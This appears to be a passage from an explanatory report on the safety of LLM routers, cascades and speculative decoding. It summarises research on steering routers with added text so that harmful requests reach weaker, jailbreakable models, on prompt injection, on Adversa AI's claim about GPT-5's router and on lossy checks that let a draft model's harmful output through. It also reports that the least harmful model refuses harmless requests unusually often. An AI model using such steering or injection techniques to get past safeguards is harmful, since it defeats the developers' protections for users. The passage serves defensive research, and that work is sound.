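
A developer could instead train a router to predict harm directly. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this with published results from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. The results covered 44 models, each of which had answered the same 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two AI judges had scored the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. Because every model had answered every request, they could calculate any router's results without running the models again.

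Bhatti and Vaddina's router uses the words of a request to estimate how likely each model is to answer it harmfully, then picks the model with the lowest estimate. An adjustable setting determines how much weight the router gives to the individual request versus each model's average. At one extreme, the router ignores the request and always uses the same model. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned this setting on the training data.

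A safety router has to handle kinds of attack that its developer didn't anticipate. To simulate this, Bhatti and Vaddina trained the router on some categories of request and tested it on the others, then repeated this until they had tested every category.

The study compared the router with a single model chosen in two different ways. The hindsight pick is the model that did least harm on the test requests. No developer could make that choice in advance, so it is an unfair standard for the router. The honest pick is the model that did least harm on the training categories, which is information a developer would have.

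| Models to choose from | Hindsight pick | Honest pick | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1873 | 0.2299 | 0.2228 |
| 3 | 0.1278 | 0.1951 | 0.1814 |
| 5 | 0.0654 | 0.1622 | 0.1386 |
| 44 | 0.0000 | 0.1127 | 0.0819 |

The figures are the share of requests that got a harmful answer. The two-model row is an average over 200 random pairs of models. For every 10,000 harmful requests, the router gives 2,228 harmful answers, which is 355 more than the hindsight pick and 71 fewer than the honest pick. A researcher would therefore conclude that routing makes a system less safe if they compared it with the hindsight pick, but slightly safer if they compared it with the honest pick.

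The hindsight pick improves quickly as the number of models grows, because one of them is more likely to do well on a particular test. With all 44 models to choose from, at least one gave no harmful answers in each round of testing, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the hindsight pick. Shihab and colleagues had already proved that choosing the single model by its results on the test questions makes it look better, on average, than it is. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how large this effect can be when the results are rates of harmful answers.

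### Where the router's small advantage comes from

A router can change the outcome only for requests that it sends somewhere other than the fixed model. The difference in harm between the two is therefore

excess harm = share of requests moved × average harm added per moved request

A router does better than a single model if the requests it moves to another model get safer answers. For example, if it moves 10% of requests and the rate of harmful answers to those requests falls by 5 percentage points, the overall rate falls by half a percentage point.

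The router did little routing in the 44-model test. In three of the five rounds, it sent every request to the honest pick. In the other two, it sent every request to one other model, and harm on those requests fell by an average of 7.7 points. Overall, the router moved 40% of requests, and 40% × −7.7 is about −3.1 points, which is its whole advantage in the last row of the table.

In effect, the router chose one model for everything in each round, and sometimes it chose a better one than the honest pick. With pairs of models, the router similarly used the honest pick's model for every test request in 91% of cases. The median difference between the router and the honest pick was zero. The experiment therefore mostly compares two ways of choosing a single model, and gives little evidence that choosing separately for each request helps against unfamiliar attacks.

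The same formula applies to Anthropic's fallback, which affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch. Switching models could change safety only for the requests it moved. But Bhatti and Vaddina's result doesn't show that the fallback fails, because their router had to predict which of several models would misbehave, while Anthropic's classifiers screen for a few known dangers.

Routing worked much better when the router had seen examples of every category of request in training. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this by repeating the experiment with requests assigned to training and testing at random. The AUROC of the router's harm predictions rose from 0.65 to 0.86, and with two models, the router beat even the hindsight pick by 2.4 percentage points. A developer who mostly faces known kinds of attack could reasonably expect a router to help.

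The hindsight effect varies a lot in size but not in direction. It was 4.1 points larger when categories were held out than under random assignment, but this difference fell to 1.1 points without the 100 copyright requests. With all 44 models, the effect was 11.3 points when either judge's verdict counted and 1.2 points when only the GPT judge's did. The router and the honest pick tied on the GPT judge's scores.

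Bhatti and Vaddina also measured the benefit of picking a model in hindsight on six more sets of safety tests, but they didn't measure a router's performance on those sets. The benefit passed the statistical test they had fixed beforehand on three of the seven sets. On AIR-Bench, the largest, hindsight added only half a point with categories held out. Researchers should stop using the hindsight pick as the main comparison, but doing so will sometimes make little difference.

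### Choosing a model before an injection arrives

Prompt injection is harder for a router to handle because it may have to choose a model before the attack is visible. If the office assistant opens the contract with a tool, the router has already picked a model by the time the hidden instruction appears.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated an upper limit for such a router on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents use tools and some of the tools' results contain injections. They assumed a perfect router that knew how every model would behave in every scenario, so a real router would achieve less. The perfect router would have reduced harm by at most 1.8 percentage points compared with the honest pick, and by about one point compared with the hindsight pick.

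The limit is low mainly because one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already very safe on these tests, with harm in only 0.2% of scenarios. The 28 model configurations could be compared on only one family of attacks. A router might gain much more from a group of models with different weaknesses, and Bhatti and Vaddina call the lack of a test on such a group the main gap in their evidence. The limit doesn't apply to a system that can switch models partway through a task, after reading the injection.

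Other defences helped more on these tests. The strongest cut the share of attacks that caused harm through GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%. A developer worried about injections should probably work on those defences before building a router.

A cascade can add some protection by escalating risky requests, but often most of the protection comes from its first model. Bhatti and Vaddina tested 96 cascades on AgentDojo, and 13 remained useful while doing less harm than fixed choices of model at the same planned cost. In 12 of the 13, the cheap first model did no harm by itself on the tests used for the comparison, so escalation couldn't reduce harm further. In the other, escalation cut harm from 5.9% to 0.3%.

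### What the safest model refuses

These harm figures don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models did so 1.62 times as often as the median model and ranked 37th of 44 on this measure. A developer who used this one model for everything would annoy many ordinary users.

A router could avoid this by sending harmful requests to the cautious model and everything else to a more useful one. The HELM comparison doesn't measure this benefit, because all 393 requests were harmful. The case for safety routing is therefore strongest on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, where using any single model means compromising between caution and usefulness.

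### A router that predicts usefulness and security separately

Zhang and colleagues built SCRouter for such a mixture. It chooses among their 12 models, which have 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and 12 limits on answer length, for a total of 144 options. Length matters because a refusal can be short. One of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, was most secure with a limit of 120 tokens, but it scored only 40.5% on usefulness, compared with 79.4% with about 4,000 tokens.

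For each request, a small probe first estimates the probability w that security matters. SCRouter then predicts how useful (U) and how secure (S) the answer would be under each option, allowing for the chance that the answer gets cut off, and combines the two:

quality = (1 − w) × U + w × S

Finally, it weighs quality against cost, using a setting that the developer controls.

Suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for security, and model B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the costs are equal, the choice depends on w.

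| Request | w | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.71 | A |
| Harmful request that the probe recognises | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.88 | B |
| Harmful request that the probe misjudges | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | A |

In the last row, the router sends a harmful request to the less secure model even though it correctly predicted both models' security. Such mistakes become common on unfamiliar material. The probe recognised 99.6% of security-related requests from the sources it was trained on, but only 74.2% of those from new sources. It also misclassified about 13% of ordinary requests from new sources, which could then get unnecessarily cautious or short answers.

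Over a range of costs, three versions of SCRouter closed 59.9% to 60.9% of the gap between random and perfect choices on familiar sources, while the best existing router that Zhang and colleagues tested closed 48.0%. On nine new sources, SCRouter closed 46.9% to 50.2%, and the best existing router closed 27.7%. Predicting usefulness and security separately matters most. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two predictions into one, SCRouter's score on familiar sources fell by 11 points.

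These are large improvements over other routers. But the published results don't include a score for the best single model, and the scale makes it hard to guess what it would be. A router can close most of the gap between random and perfect choices and still do no better than one model used throughout, as happened in Bhatti and Vaddina's data. When they picked at random from pairs of models, 33.2% of requests got harmful answers, and perfect choices would have reduced this to 15.7%. A version of their router that relied fully on its predictions for each request got 22.4%, which closed 62% of the gap. A single model picked with hindsight got 21.6%, which closed 66%.

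SCRouter's tests on unfamiliar material are better than most, though they measure something slightly different from Bhatti and Vaddina's. The nine new sources contain different questions from the training data but mostly cover the same kinds of problem, such as toxic language or leaked personal information. In another test, Zhang and colleagues left out each of the 15 training sources in turn. Nine of these each covered a different kind of security problem, so this test came close to holding out whole categories. SCRouter closed 50.5% to 54.9% of the gap on average, compared with 34.7% for the best rival. That average includes six sources of ordinary questions, so it could hide poor results on some security problems.

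### What would settle the question

The two experiments don't contradict each other. Bhatti and Vaddina found that a simple router did almost no better than a fixed model when all the requests were harmful and of an unfamiliar kind. Zhang and colleagues found that a more elaborate router beat other routers on a mixture of requests, but they didn't show whether it beat a fixed model.

A decisive test would run SCRouter and a fairly chosen single model on the same mixture of requests, with whole categories of harmful requests held out. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that researchers declare in advance which categories they will hold out, choose the single model using only training data, and publish the result for each request so that others can redo the comparison. They searched for an earlier evaluation of safety routing published in enough detail for this and found none.

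Much of the necessary data already exists. Zhang and colleagues ran all 144 options on each of their 38,869 main requests, and they say they have released the resulting benchmark. Anyone with the full results could use the training categories to choose one option, then calculate its score on the other categories.

The test should report harm, refusals of harmless requests, usefulness and cost separately. Almost half of Zhang and colleagues' main requests concern security, a far larger share than most products would receive, so a combined score would exaggerate the benefit of handling them well. The test should also count severe harms separately from minor ones, since their security tests range from dangerous requests to fairness in predicting people's incomes.

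If the fixed model also closes about half of the gap, SCRouter's advantage over other routers has little practical value. If the fixed model does much worse at the same cost, or does as well only by refusing many more harmless requests, that is a good reason to choose a model for each request. Either result would apply only to requests that were not written to mislead the router.

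## Whether the choice of model can be steered from outside

A router has to use much less compute than the models it chooses between, so it is usually a small classifier. It estimates how much the strong model would improve the answer to each request, then compares that estimate with a threshold. The estimate depends on the wording of the request, so an attacker who can word a request to raise or lower it can influence which model answers.

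Pushing requests up to the large model costs the developer money. Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request, the large one costs 20 cents, and the router sends 75% of requests to the small one. The average cost is 5.75 cents per request, but an attacker who got every request sent to the large model would raise it to 20 cents. Pushing a request down to the small model produces a worse answer and may also expose weaker safeguards.

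With a fallback like Anthropic's, the dangerous direction is up, because an attacker wants to keep a dangerous request on the strong model.

### Control-plane integrity

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, named this problem control plane integrity. A control plane, such as a router, has integrity if hostile requests can't subvert its choice of models. To make this testable, the developer sets a policy, for example that at most 25% of requests may go to the large model. An attack succeeds if it breaks the policy, in this case by getting more than 250 of 1,000 requests sent to the large model. The definition would also cover a safety policy, such as one that no message about self-harm may go to the small model.

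Shafran and colleagues describe two financial motives for steering the choice of model. Someone may want to run up a company's bill, or to get expensive answers at a low price. If an app charges 6 cents per question because it expects to use the small model most of the time, a customer who always reaches the large model, which costs 20 cents, gains 14 cents per question.

Researchers attacked four open-source routers by adding a short piece of text to each request. When they knew exactly how the router worked, 73% to 100% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead. The same text worked on many requests. Text prepared against one router also worked on others, though less reliably, moving between 16% and 82% of requests on general-knowledge questions. The added text didn't noticeably harm the answers, so a customer could use it and still get good ones.

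They also tried the text on commercial routers in late 2024.

| Router | Requests normally sent to the strongest model used | Other requests pushed up | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All or none, depending on the text | Up to 8 times as high |

Only 9 of the 40 texts worked on OpenRouter, but each of those moved every request to a larger model. Simply asking the routers to treat a question as difficult mostly failed. These products may have changed a lot since. The experiments tested only steering toward larger models, so they provide strong evidence about cost but little about safety.

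An attacker might also influence a router through its training. Many routers learn from results collected in use, and *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that someone who sends enough requests and observes where they go may be able to bias the next round of training. Training can also become biased by accident. If a router rarely sends some kind of question to the strong model when it should, it collects few examples of the strong model succeeding on such questions, and the mistake becomes harder to correct.

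### Harmful requests that reach the weak model unaided

An attacker may not need to steer the router to reach a weaker model. In a study that appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, Kassem and colleagues built a test set of about 3,000 mostly simple requests, including 50 harmful ones. The study's summary names only one router as sending jailbreak attempts to weaker models, but in the full results, four of the five routers sent most harmful requests there.

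| Router | Harmful requests sent to the strong model | Simple coding tasks sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 4% | 100% |
| BERT (open) | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B (open) | 48% | 92% |
| Amazon's router for Meta models | 69.3% | 32% |
| Amazon's router for Anthropic models | 10% | 30% |

The first three differ in how they estimate which model would win a comparison. Choosing at random would have sent about half of the harmful requests to the strong model, so three of the five routers did far worse than chance by this measure.

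The consequences depend on the weak model. In one experiment, the matrix-factorisation router chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model that complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o refused all of the plain requests and all of those disguised with one standard jailbreak method. The router sent at least 84% of each kind to Mistral, so the system would have complied with at least that share of the requests GPT-4o alone would have refused. When the attack used persuasion instead, GPT-4o complied 60% of the time, so the router made less difference.

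Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the weaker models behind Amazon's routers complied with harmful requests. Sending 90% of those requests to a small Claude model is not a safety failure if the model refuses them. A plainly worded harmful request is easy to refuse, so a router that routes only by difficulty may be working correctly when it picks the small model.

The open routers' tendency to choose the weak model probably came from their training data. Of 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. Kassem and colleagues say someone could create a backdoor by planting misleading votes between models, but they found no sign that anyone had. Small changes in wording also affected the routers' choices, moving an average of 98% of writing, science and role-play requests from the weak model to the strong one.

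### Pushing harmful requests down on purpose

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built SCRouter, tested steering in both directions and distinguishes three risks. In cost escalation, someone intercepts an ordinary user's request and alters it so that it goes to the expensive model. In quality hijacking, the interceptor sends a difficult request to the weak model. In safety bypass, the user is the attacker and tries to get a harmful request to the model least likely to refuse it.

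For safety bypass, they used 50 harmful questions, each asked plainly and with four kinds of jailbreak, for 250 prompts in all. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of them and Mixtral-8x7B, the weak model, to 76%. Each of four open routers sent about half of the prompts to each model. If w is the share that goes to the weak model, the expected rate of harmful answers is

w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%

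When w is one half, the formula gives 43.2%, and the measured rates without an attack ranged from 40.4% to 45.2%. The next table applies the formula to the most successful attack on each router.

| Router | Sent to the weak model after the attack | Expected harmful answers | Measured harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 96.2% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Similarity ranking | 72.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
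| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT | 61.4% | 50.7% | 52.4% |

The close match shows that, in these tests, wording that fooled the router mostly did not spoil the jailbreak it accompanied, which answers one doubt about the weakest-path argument. An attacker who steered the matrix-factorisation router got a failure rate nearly as high as the weak model's own.

The attack caused only about half of the increase, however. Using that router instead of sending everything to GPT-4o had already raised the rate from 10.4% to 42.8%, and steering raised it by another 30.6 points. A developer could remove nearly all of both increases by replacing Mixtral with a model as hard to jailbreak as GPT-4o.

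Pushing requests down to the smaller model was harder than pushing them up to the larger one. On school mathematics problems, an attacker who could see the routers' scores moved 86% to 99% of eligible requests up, but only 10% to 95% down. Two of the three attacks on the Llama router backfired and sent slightly more of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o, probably because extra text tends to make a request look harder. Sun and colleagues found that attacks on deferral rules can steer cascades too.

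### A detector in front of the router

RerouteGuard is also the name of a filter that checks each request before it reaches the router. The filter compares the request with four ordinary ones, using a small network to classify each pair as the same kind or different kinds. If more than two of the four comparisons suggest an attack, the filter blocks the request. This takes about 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers.

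The filter detected close to 100% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The higher figure is safer to plan around, because the filter was 96% accurate on a separate set of 11,421 difficult but innocent requests. A developer with 10,000 such requests a day would block about 400 of them.

Existing filters did much worse. One that flags unnatural text missed every attack written in readable language, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, did about as well as guessing. Prompt Guard caught most attacks but also flagged almost every ordinary request. Having four routers vote on the model made almost no difference, because the same text worked on most of them.

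Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on attacks from the same three methods as its training data, although the individual texts were new. When they let an attacker with full knowledge of the filter optimise against it, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker who could see only its scores had no success. They measured the filter's protection only against attacks that push simple requests up to the large model. The tests left out the 250 harmful prompts and all commercial routers, so the filter's value against attempts to bypass safety measures is unknown.

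A developer also has to decide what happens to a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model stops an attacker trying to run up costs but helps one trying to reach the weak model. Sending it to the strong model does the reverse. Unless the detector can identify which model the attacker is trying to reach, rejection is safer, but it makes false alarms more annoying for users.

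### Adversa AI's claim about GPT-5

The best-known claim about a commercial product comes from Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, its *PROMISQROUTE* alleged that users could add a few words to a request to make ChatGPT's router send it to a weaker model, where old jailbreaks that GPT-5 refused would work again.

Adversa AI published screenshots of a few conversations. In the most relevant comparison, ChatGPT refused a jailbreak on its default setting, then complied when the researchers added their text. When they selected the reasoning model by hand, it refused after almost a minute. Adversa AI took the speed of the harmful answer as proof that a smaller model had written it. But the company admitted that in an earlier test it had no guarantee which model had answered. It reported no success rate or repeated trials.

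OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes part of the claim plausible. OpenAI designed the router to take account of what users asked for, including a request to think hard, so users could steer it to some extent. The fast model was also easier to jailbreak, giving unsafe answers to 6.6% of jailbreaks about non-violent crime, compared with 0.5% for the reasoning model. OpenAI describes real-time biology monitors for all traffic to the reasoning model and its mini version, but doesn't describe the same monitors for the fast model.

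Other parts of Adversa AI's claim don't fit well with OpenAI's system card. Adversa AI suggested that requests were going to GPT-4 or GPT-5 nano and that the weak model lacked safety training. But OpenAI listed nano as a model for developers, not as part of ChatGPT, and gave all the GPT-5 models its latest safety training.

The screenshots also have other possible explanations. The same fast model could have answered both times, with the new wording or chance changing the answer. ChatGPT's router was also unreliable that month. A week before Adversa AI's post, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Fortune he believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models.

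OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the allegation. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* repeated it without a response from the company, and Zhang and colleagues cite the alleged attack as real without testing it. Adversa AI showed that changing a prompt could change ChatGPT's answer, but not that the router was the cause. Settling that question would have required many trials and a record of which model answered each one.

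Even if the claim was right, some attackers had little to gain from steering, because OpenAI had by then brought GPT-4o back for paying users, who could pick the older model from a menu. Steering matters most when users can't choose the weaker model themselves, or when someone other than the user does the steering. For example, a contract given to the office assistant could contain text that pushes the request to a small model, along with a hidden instruction that the small model is more likely to follow. Shafran and colleagues leave this kind of indirect attack to future research.

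### What the defences cost

A defence that costs as much as the strong model defeats the purpose of routing. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues reject having another capable model inspect or rewrite each request. The table compares four cheaper defences, using the prices from the start of this section and invented figures for how often each one applies.

| Defence | Assumption | Average cost per request |
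|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.75 cents |
| Same safeguards on every path | Adds a 0.2-cent check to the small model's requests | 5.90 cents |
| Minimum model for sensitive subjects | Applies to 5% of requests | 6.46 cents |
| Escalation that lasts for the conversation | Keeps a further 4% of messages on the large model | 6.51 cents |
| Detector in front of the router | Costs almost nothing to run | About 5.75 cents, but blocks up to 4% of innocent requests |

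Putting the same safeguards on every path makes steering less useful, though it doesn't stop it. It is the only one of the four defences that doesn't depend on recognising an attack or a sensitive subject before choosing a model. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief executive, recommended something similar in SecurityWeek: a guardrail before the router and better safety training for every model. Building the safeguards may be the main expense. A probe that reads one model's internal activity must be retrained to work on another, and extra training can't always make a small model refuse as reliably as a large one. This defence does nothing about inflated costs.

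A minimum-model rule keeps certain requests from going to a model below a given level, however easy they look. This costs more because the large model answers many requests that the small one could have handled. OpenAI's distress routing was a rule of this type, and its removal for free and Go users shows that the cost is a practical problem. The system also has to recognise the subject of a request, and an attacker can try to fool that step too. A rule based on tools is harder to fool. If the office assistant always uses the large model when it can send email, the wording of a request can't change that. For dangerous skills such as virus design, the developer may want a maximum instead, as with Anthropic's fallback.

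Most routers judge each message separately, as Xue and colleagues point out, so an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version reaches the small model. Suppose a detector catches half of such messages and the attacker sends ten. If each message is routed separately, about five reach the small model. If the first detected message and all later ones go to the large model, only about one reaches the small model, assuming the detector's misses are independent.

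Keeping a conversation on the large model after escalation makes false alarms more expensive, since one mistake sends every later message there too. Reusing text the large model has already processed can offset part of the extra cost. An attacker who wants to run up the bill could trigger escalation once at the start of each conversation, and one who wants the small model can start a new conversation. The developer would have to track accounts as well as conversations to prevent either.

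Tracking accounts helps against cost attacks more generally. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose requests go to the strong model unusually often and setting a separate threshold for each of them. This needs little computation, but it penalises people who simply ask hard questions, takes time to establish what is normal for each user, and fails if an attacker can keep opening accounts.

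## Whether checking by the large model removes the small model's influence

In speculative decoding, an attacker can't steer a request to one model or the other, because both work on every request. The small draft model proposes the next few words, and the large target model keeps or replaces them. The check may still let through some of the small model's poor choices. A lossless check provably prevents this, but lossy checks allow it. In the first systematic study of the question, lossy checks made jailbreaks and prompt injections far more successful while reducing accuracy only slightly.

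### The acceptance rule

The rule compares p, the probability that the draft model gave each drafted word (strictly, each token), with q, the probability that the target model gives that word in the same place. A round of lossless decoding has five steps.

1. The draft model writes several words, say five, picking each at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The target model reads the text so far and all five words in a single pass, and calculates its own probabilities at every position.
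3. Working from left to right, the system keeps each word with probability min(1, q/p). It always keeps a word that the target model rates at least as likely as the draft model does. If the target model rates a word a quarter as likely, the system keeps it a quarter of the time.
4. At the first rejection, the system throws away the rest of the draft, because the later words followed from one that has gone. To choose a replacement, it calculates q − p for every possible word, sets the negative results to zero and scales the others so that they add up to 1.
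5. If all five words survive, the target model adds a sixth.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the answer can begin only with a word that starts a refusal, such as "Sorry", or one that starts to comply, such as "Sure". The draft model would comply 60% of the time and the target model 5%.

| First word | Draft (p) | Target (q) | Chance of keeping it | Kept drafts | Replacements | Total |
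|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Comply | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The system keeps only one in twelve of the drafts that comply, which leaves a compliant draft in 5% of cases (0.6 × 0.083 = 0.05). It replaces every rejected draft with a refusal, because refusing is the only option to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. The final probabilities of complying and refusing exactly match the target model's.

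This works for any number of words and any probabilities. If R is the chance of a rejection, the chance that the system outputs a word x is

p(x) × min(1, q(x)/p(x)) + R × max(0, q(x) − p(x)) / R

The first term is the chance of drafting the word and keeping it, which equals the smaller of p and q. The second is the chance of a rejection, R, times the chance that x is the replacement. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the total amount by which the draft model overrates some words equals the total amount by which it underrates others. That total is also the chance of a rejection, so the scaling in step 4 divides by R, and R cancels in the second term. The sum is q + 0 if p is larger than q and p + (q − p) if p is smaller, so it equals q in both cases.

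Each word is drawn with the target model's probabilities given the words before it, so the whole answer is too. The proof assumes nothing about the draft model, and Leviathan and colleagues point out that the guarantee would hold even if the draft model picked words at random. If the draft model began every answer by complying, p (q in their notation) would be 1, the system would keep 5% of its drafts, and 5% of answers would comply. The developer would notice only that the system had become slower.

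With lossless checking, the system is exactly as safe as the large target model working alone. A hidden instruction in a contract therefore has no effect if only the draft model follows it, but checking doesn't help if the target model follows it too.

### What a looser rule does to the example

A developer can speed up the system by keeping more of the draft, for example by adding a constant to the chance of keeping each word. With a constant of 0.2, the chance of keeping a draft that complies rises from 0.083 to 0.283. The system then complies 0.6 × 0.283 = 17% of the time, more than three times as often as the target model.

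Adding a constant does the most relative damage when the target model is safest. If the target model would comply with a request only 0.1% of the time, the same constant raises that rate to 12.1%.

In their original paper, Leviathan and colleagues suggested a safer method that multiplies instead of adding. The developer limits how many times more likely any word can become than it is under the target model. With a limit of two, a probability of 0.1% could rise only to 0.2%. The table shows the paper's calculated speeds for a translation model, based on the share of drafted words it would keep, alongside the rate of complying in the two-word example.

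| Limit on how much likelier a word may become | Speed compared with the target model alone | Answers that begin by complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time (lossless) | 2.5 times | 5% |
| 2 times | 3.1 times | 10% |
| 3.3 times | 3.6 times | 17% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 50% |

A limit of ten may be harmless in translation, where many wordings are equally good, but it removes most of the protection against a request that the target model refuses 95% of the time.

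### A draft model trained to be harmful

The proof assumes that the software follows the mathematics exactly. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption with vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable word, so the system keeps a drafted word only if the target model would have picked the same one (*Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, 2026).

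The main experiment produced 16,783 samples from three pairs of small models, with targets of 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. The 953 prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. With strict checking, 90.66% of 2,859 answers were identical to what the target model wrote alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. Checking several words at once changes the order of the arithmetic, which can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word. In ten of the 267 cases, the difference changed whether the answer was safe.

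In the harshest test, Kadadekar took human judgements about which of two answers was less harmful, swapped the labels, and trained a draft model on them. By itself, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. But when an unchanged 3-billion-parameter target model checked the drafts, the system produced identical text with the harmful and normal draft models in all 4,006 comparisons. It refused 79% of harmful requests with either one, the same as the target model alone.

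The normal draft model seems to have been more cautious than the target model, although the two models' refusal rates may come from slightly different sets of prompts. Lossless checking removed the good influence of this caution as thoroughly as it removed the bad influence.

The 4,006 comparisons reuse prompts, running the 953 prompts under two checking rules and 420 prompts at five different draft lengths. That is enough repetition to expose an obvious fault in the software, but it covers a narrower range of requests than 4,006 different prompts would.

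The test also has more serious limits. Many products run above temperature zero, where a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester can't compare texts one by one. The proof still applies, but detecting a fault would take much more data. A tester would need about 8,000 answers from each system to have a good chance of distinguishing a 5% compliance rate from a 6% rate. Kadadekar's only large target model, with 70 billion parameters, refused 83.9% of harmful requests with a draft model's help, but Kadadekar didn't run it alone for comparison.

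Kadadekar also saw the results before deciding how large a difference would count as a failure. This is less of a problem because the largest difference in the main comparisons of refusals was between 79% and 78%, and it came from changing the computer's number format, not the draft model. The format change altered roughly half of all answers but moved no safety score by more than 2.7 points.

One of the rules Kadadekar tested is normally lossy, and it did no measurable harm either. At temperature zero, however, that rule also requires a nearly exact match, so the result is weak evidence about looser checking in general.

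A lossless check protects the wording of an answer but not its timing. Kadadekar describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues in which an observer used the timing of speculative decoding to identify users' inputs and extract stored data. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mistletoe* that an attacker can also add text to a prompt to make the target model reject most of the draft, which removes the speedup but leaves the answer largely unchanged.

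### How much safety lossy checking loses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six lossy methods on two families of open-weight models. (Two other groups, also led by Zhangs, studied routers.) The Qwen3 pair had a draft model with 0.6 billion parameters and a target model with 8 billion. The Llama 3 pair had 1 billion and 8 billion. They used 200 jailbreaks, 200 prompt injections, 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems, mostly at temperature zero.

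To compare such different tests, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the target model's advantage over the draft model the system kept:

retention = (x − draft) / (target − draft)

Here x is the system's score, and the other two terms are the scores of the two models on their own. The Qwen3 draft model resisted 19.5% of jailbreaks and the target model 89.5%. A system that resisted 54.5% would have a retention of 0.5, because it kept 35 of the 70 points that separate the two models.

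The next table gives the average retention of the six methods with Qwen3, over a range of settings from cautious to aggressive. The other columns show the scores as failure rates, which are easier to interpret.

| Failure | Draft alone | Target alone | Lossless | Lossy average | Lossy retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak succeeded | 80.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 25.8% | 0.78 |
| Injection succeeded | 97.0% | 18.0% | 24.7% | 41.7% | 0.70 |
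| Programming problem failed | 60.4% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 20.4% | 0.87 |
| Mathematics problem failed | 50.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 0.93 |

In every hundred tests of each kind, the system with lossy checking got about three more mathematics problems wrong than the target model alone, but let through 15 more jailbreaks and 24 more injections. The Llama results were similar, and the jailbreak success rate rose from 8.5% to 34.3%. A developer who tuned the system on programming and mathematics would probably have found it acceptable. Safety began to fall when the system kept about 30% of drafted words, whereas accuracy often held up until it kept about 70%.

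The lossless column should match the target model's own results, but it doesn't always. Lossless checking let through 6.7 percentage points more injections with Qwen3 (about 13 prompts) and 7.4 points more jailbreaks with Llama (about 15 prompts) than the target models did alone. Rounding, inconsistent scoring by the AI judge or a software fault could explain these gaps. Whatever the cause, differences of a few points in this study don't mean much. The increases under lossy checking are too large and consistent to dismiss in the same way.

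Retention also makes the problem look smaller than it is. The two models are much further apart on safety than on accuracy, so losing the same fraction of the gap means losing more points. If the draft model resisted 85% of jailbreaks and the target model 90%, a retention of 0.78 would mean a loss of only about one point. The Qwen3 and Llama draft models were both very easy to jailbreak. A developer who wants looser checking could choose a safer draft model, although the study didn't test one.

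### What the six methods gain in speed

The methods differ in when they keep a word that the target model wouldn't have chosen, and the differences matter a great deal.

| Method | When it keeps such a word | Jailbreak retention, Qwen3 | Jailbreak retention, Llama | Speed on mathematics, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | Never | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.81 times |
| MARS | It was the target's close second choice | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.86 times |
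| FSD | The two models' probabilities are similar | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.59 times |
| FLy | The target sees several plausible words | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.96 times |
| LossySD | At random, by adding a constant | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.91 times |
| BiLD | The target doesn't find it very unlikely | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.74 times |
| SpecCascade | A mixture of both models allows it | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.83 times |

On ordinary work, lossy checking was only slightly faster than lossless checking. Lossless checking made the Qwen3 target model 1.81 times as fast at mathematics, and the lossy methods averaged 1.82. In programming, the speedup was 1.65 with lossless checking and averaged 1.76 with the lossy methods. Lossy checking was much faster only on the attacks. On jailbreaks, for example, the speedup was 1.05 with lossless checking and averaged 1.54 with the lossy methods.

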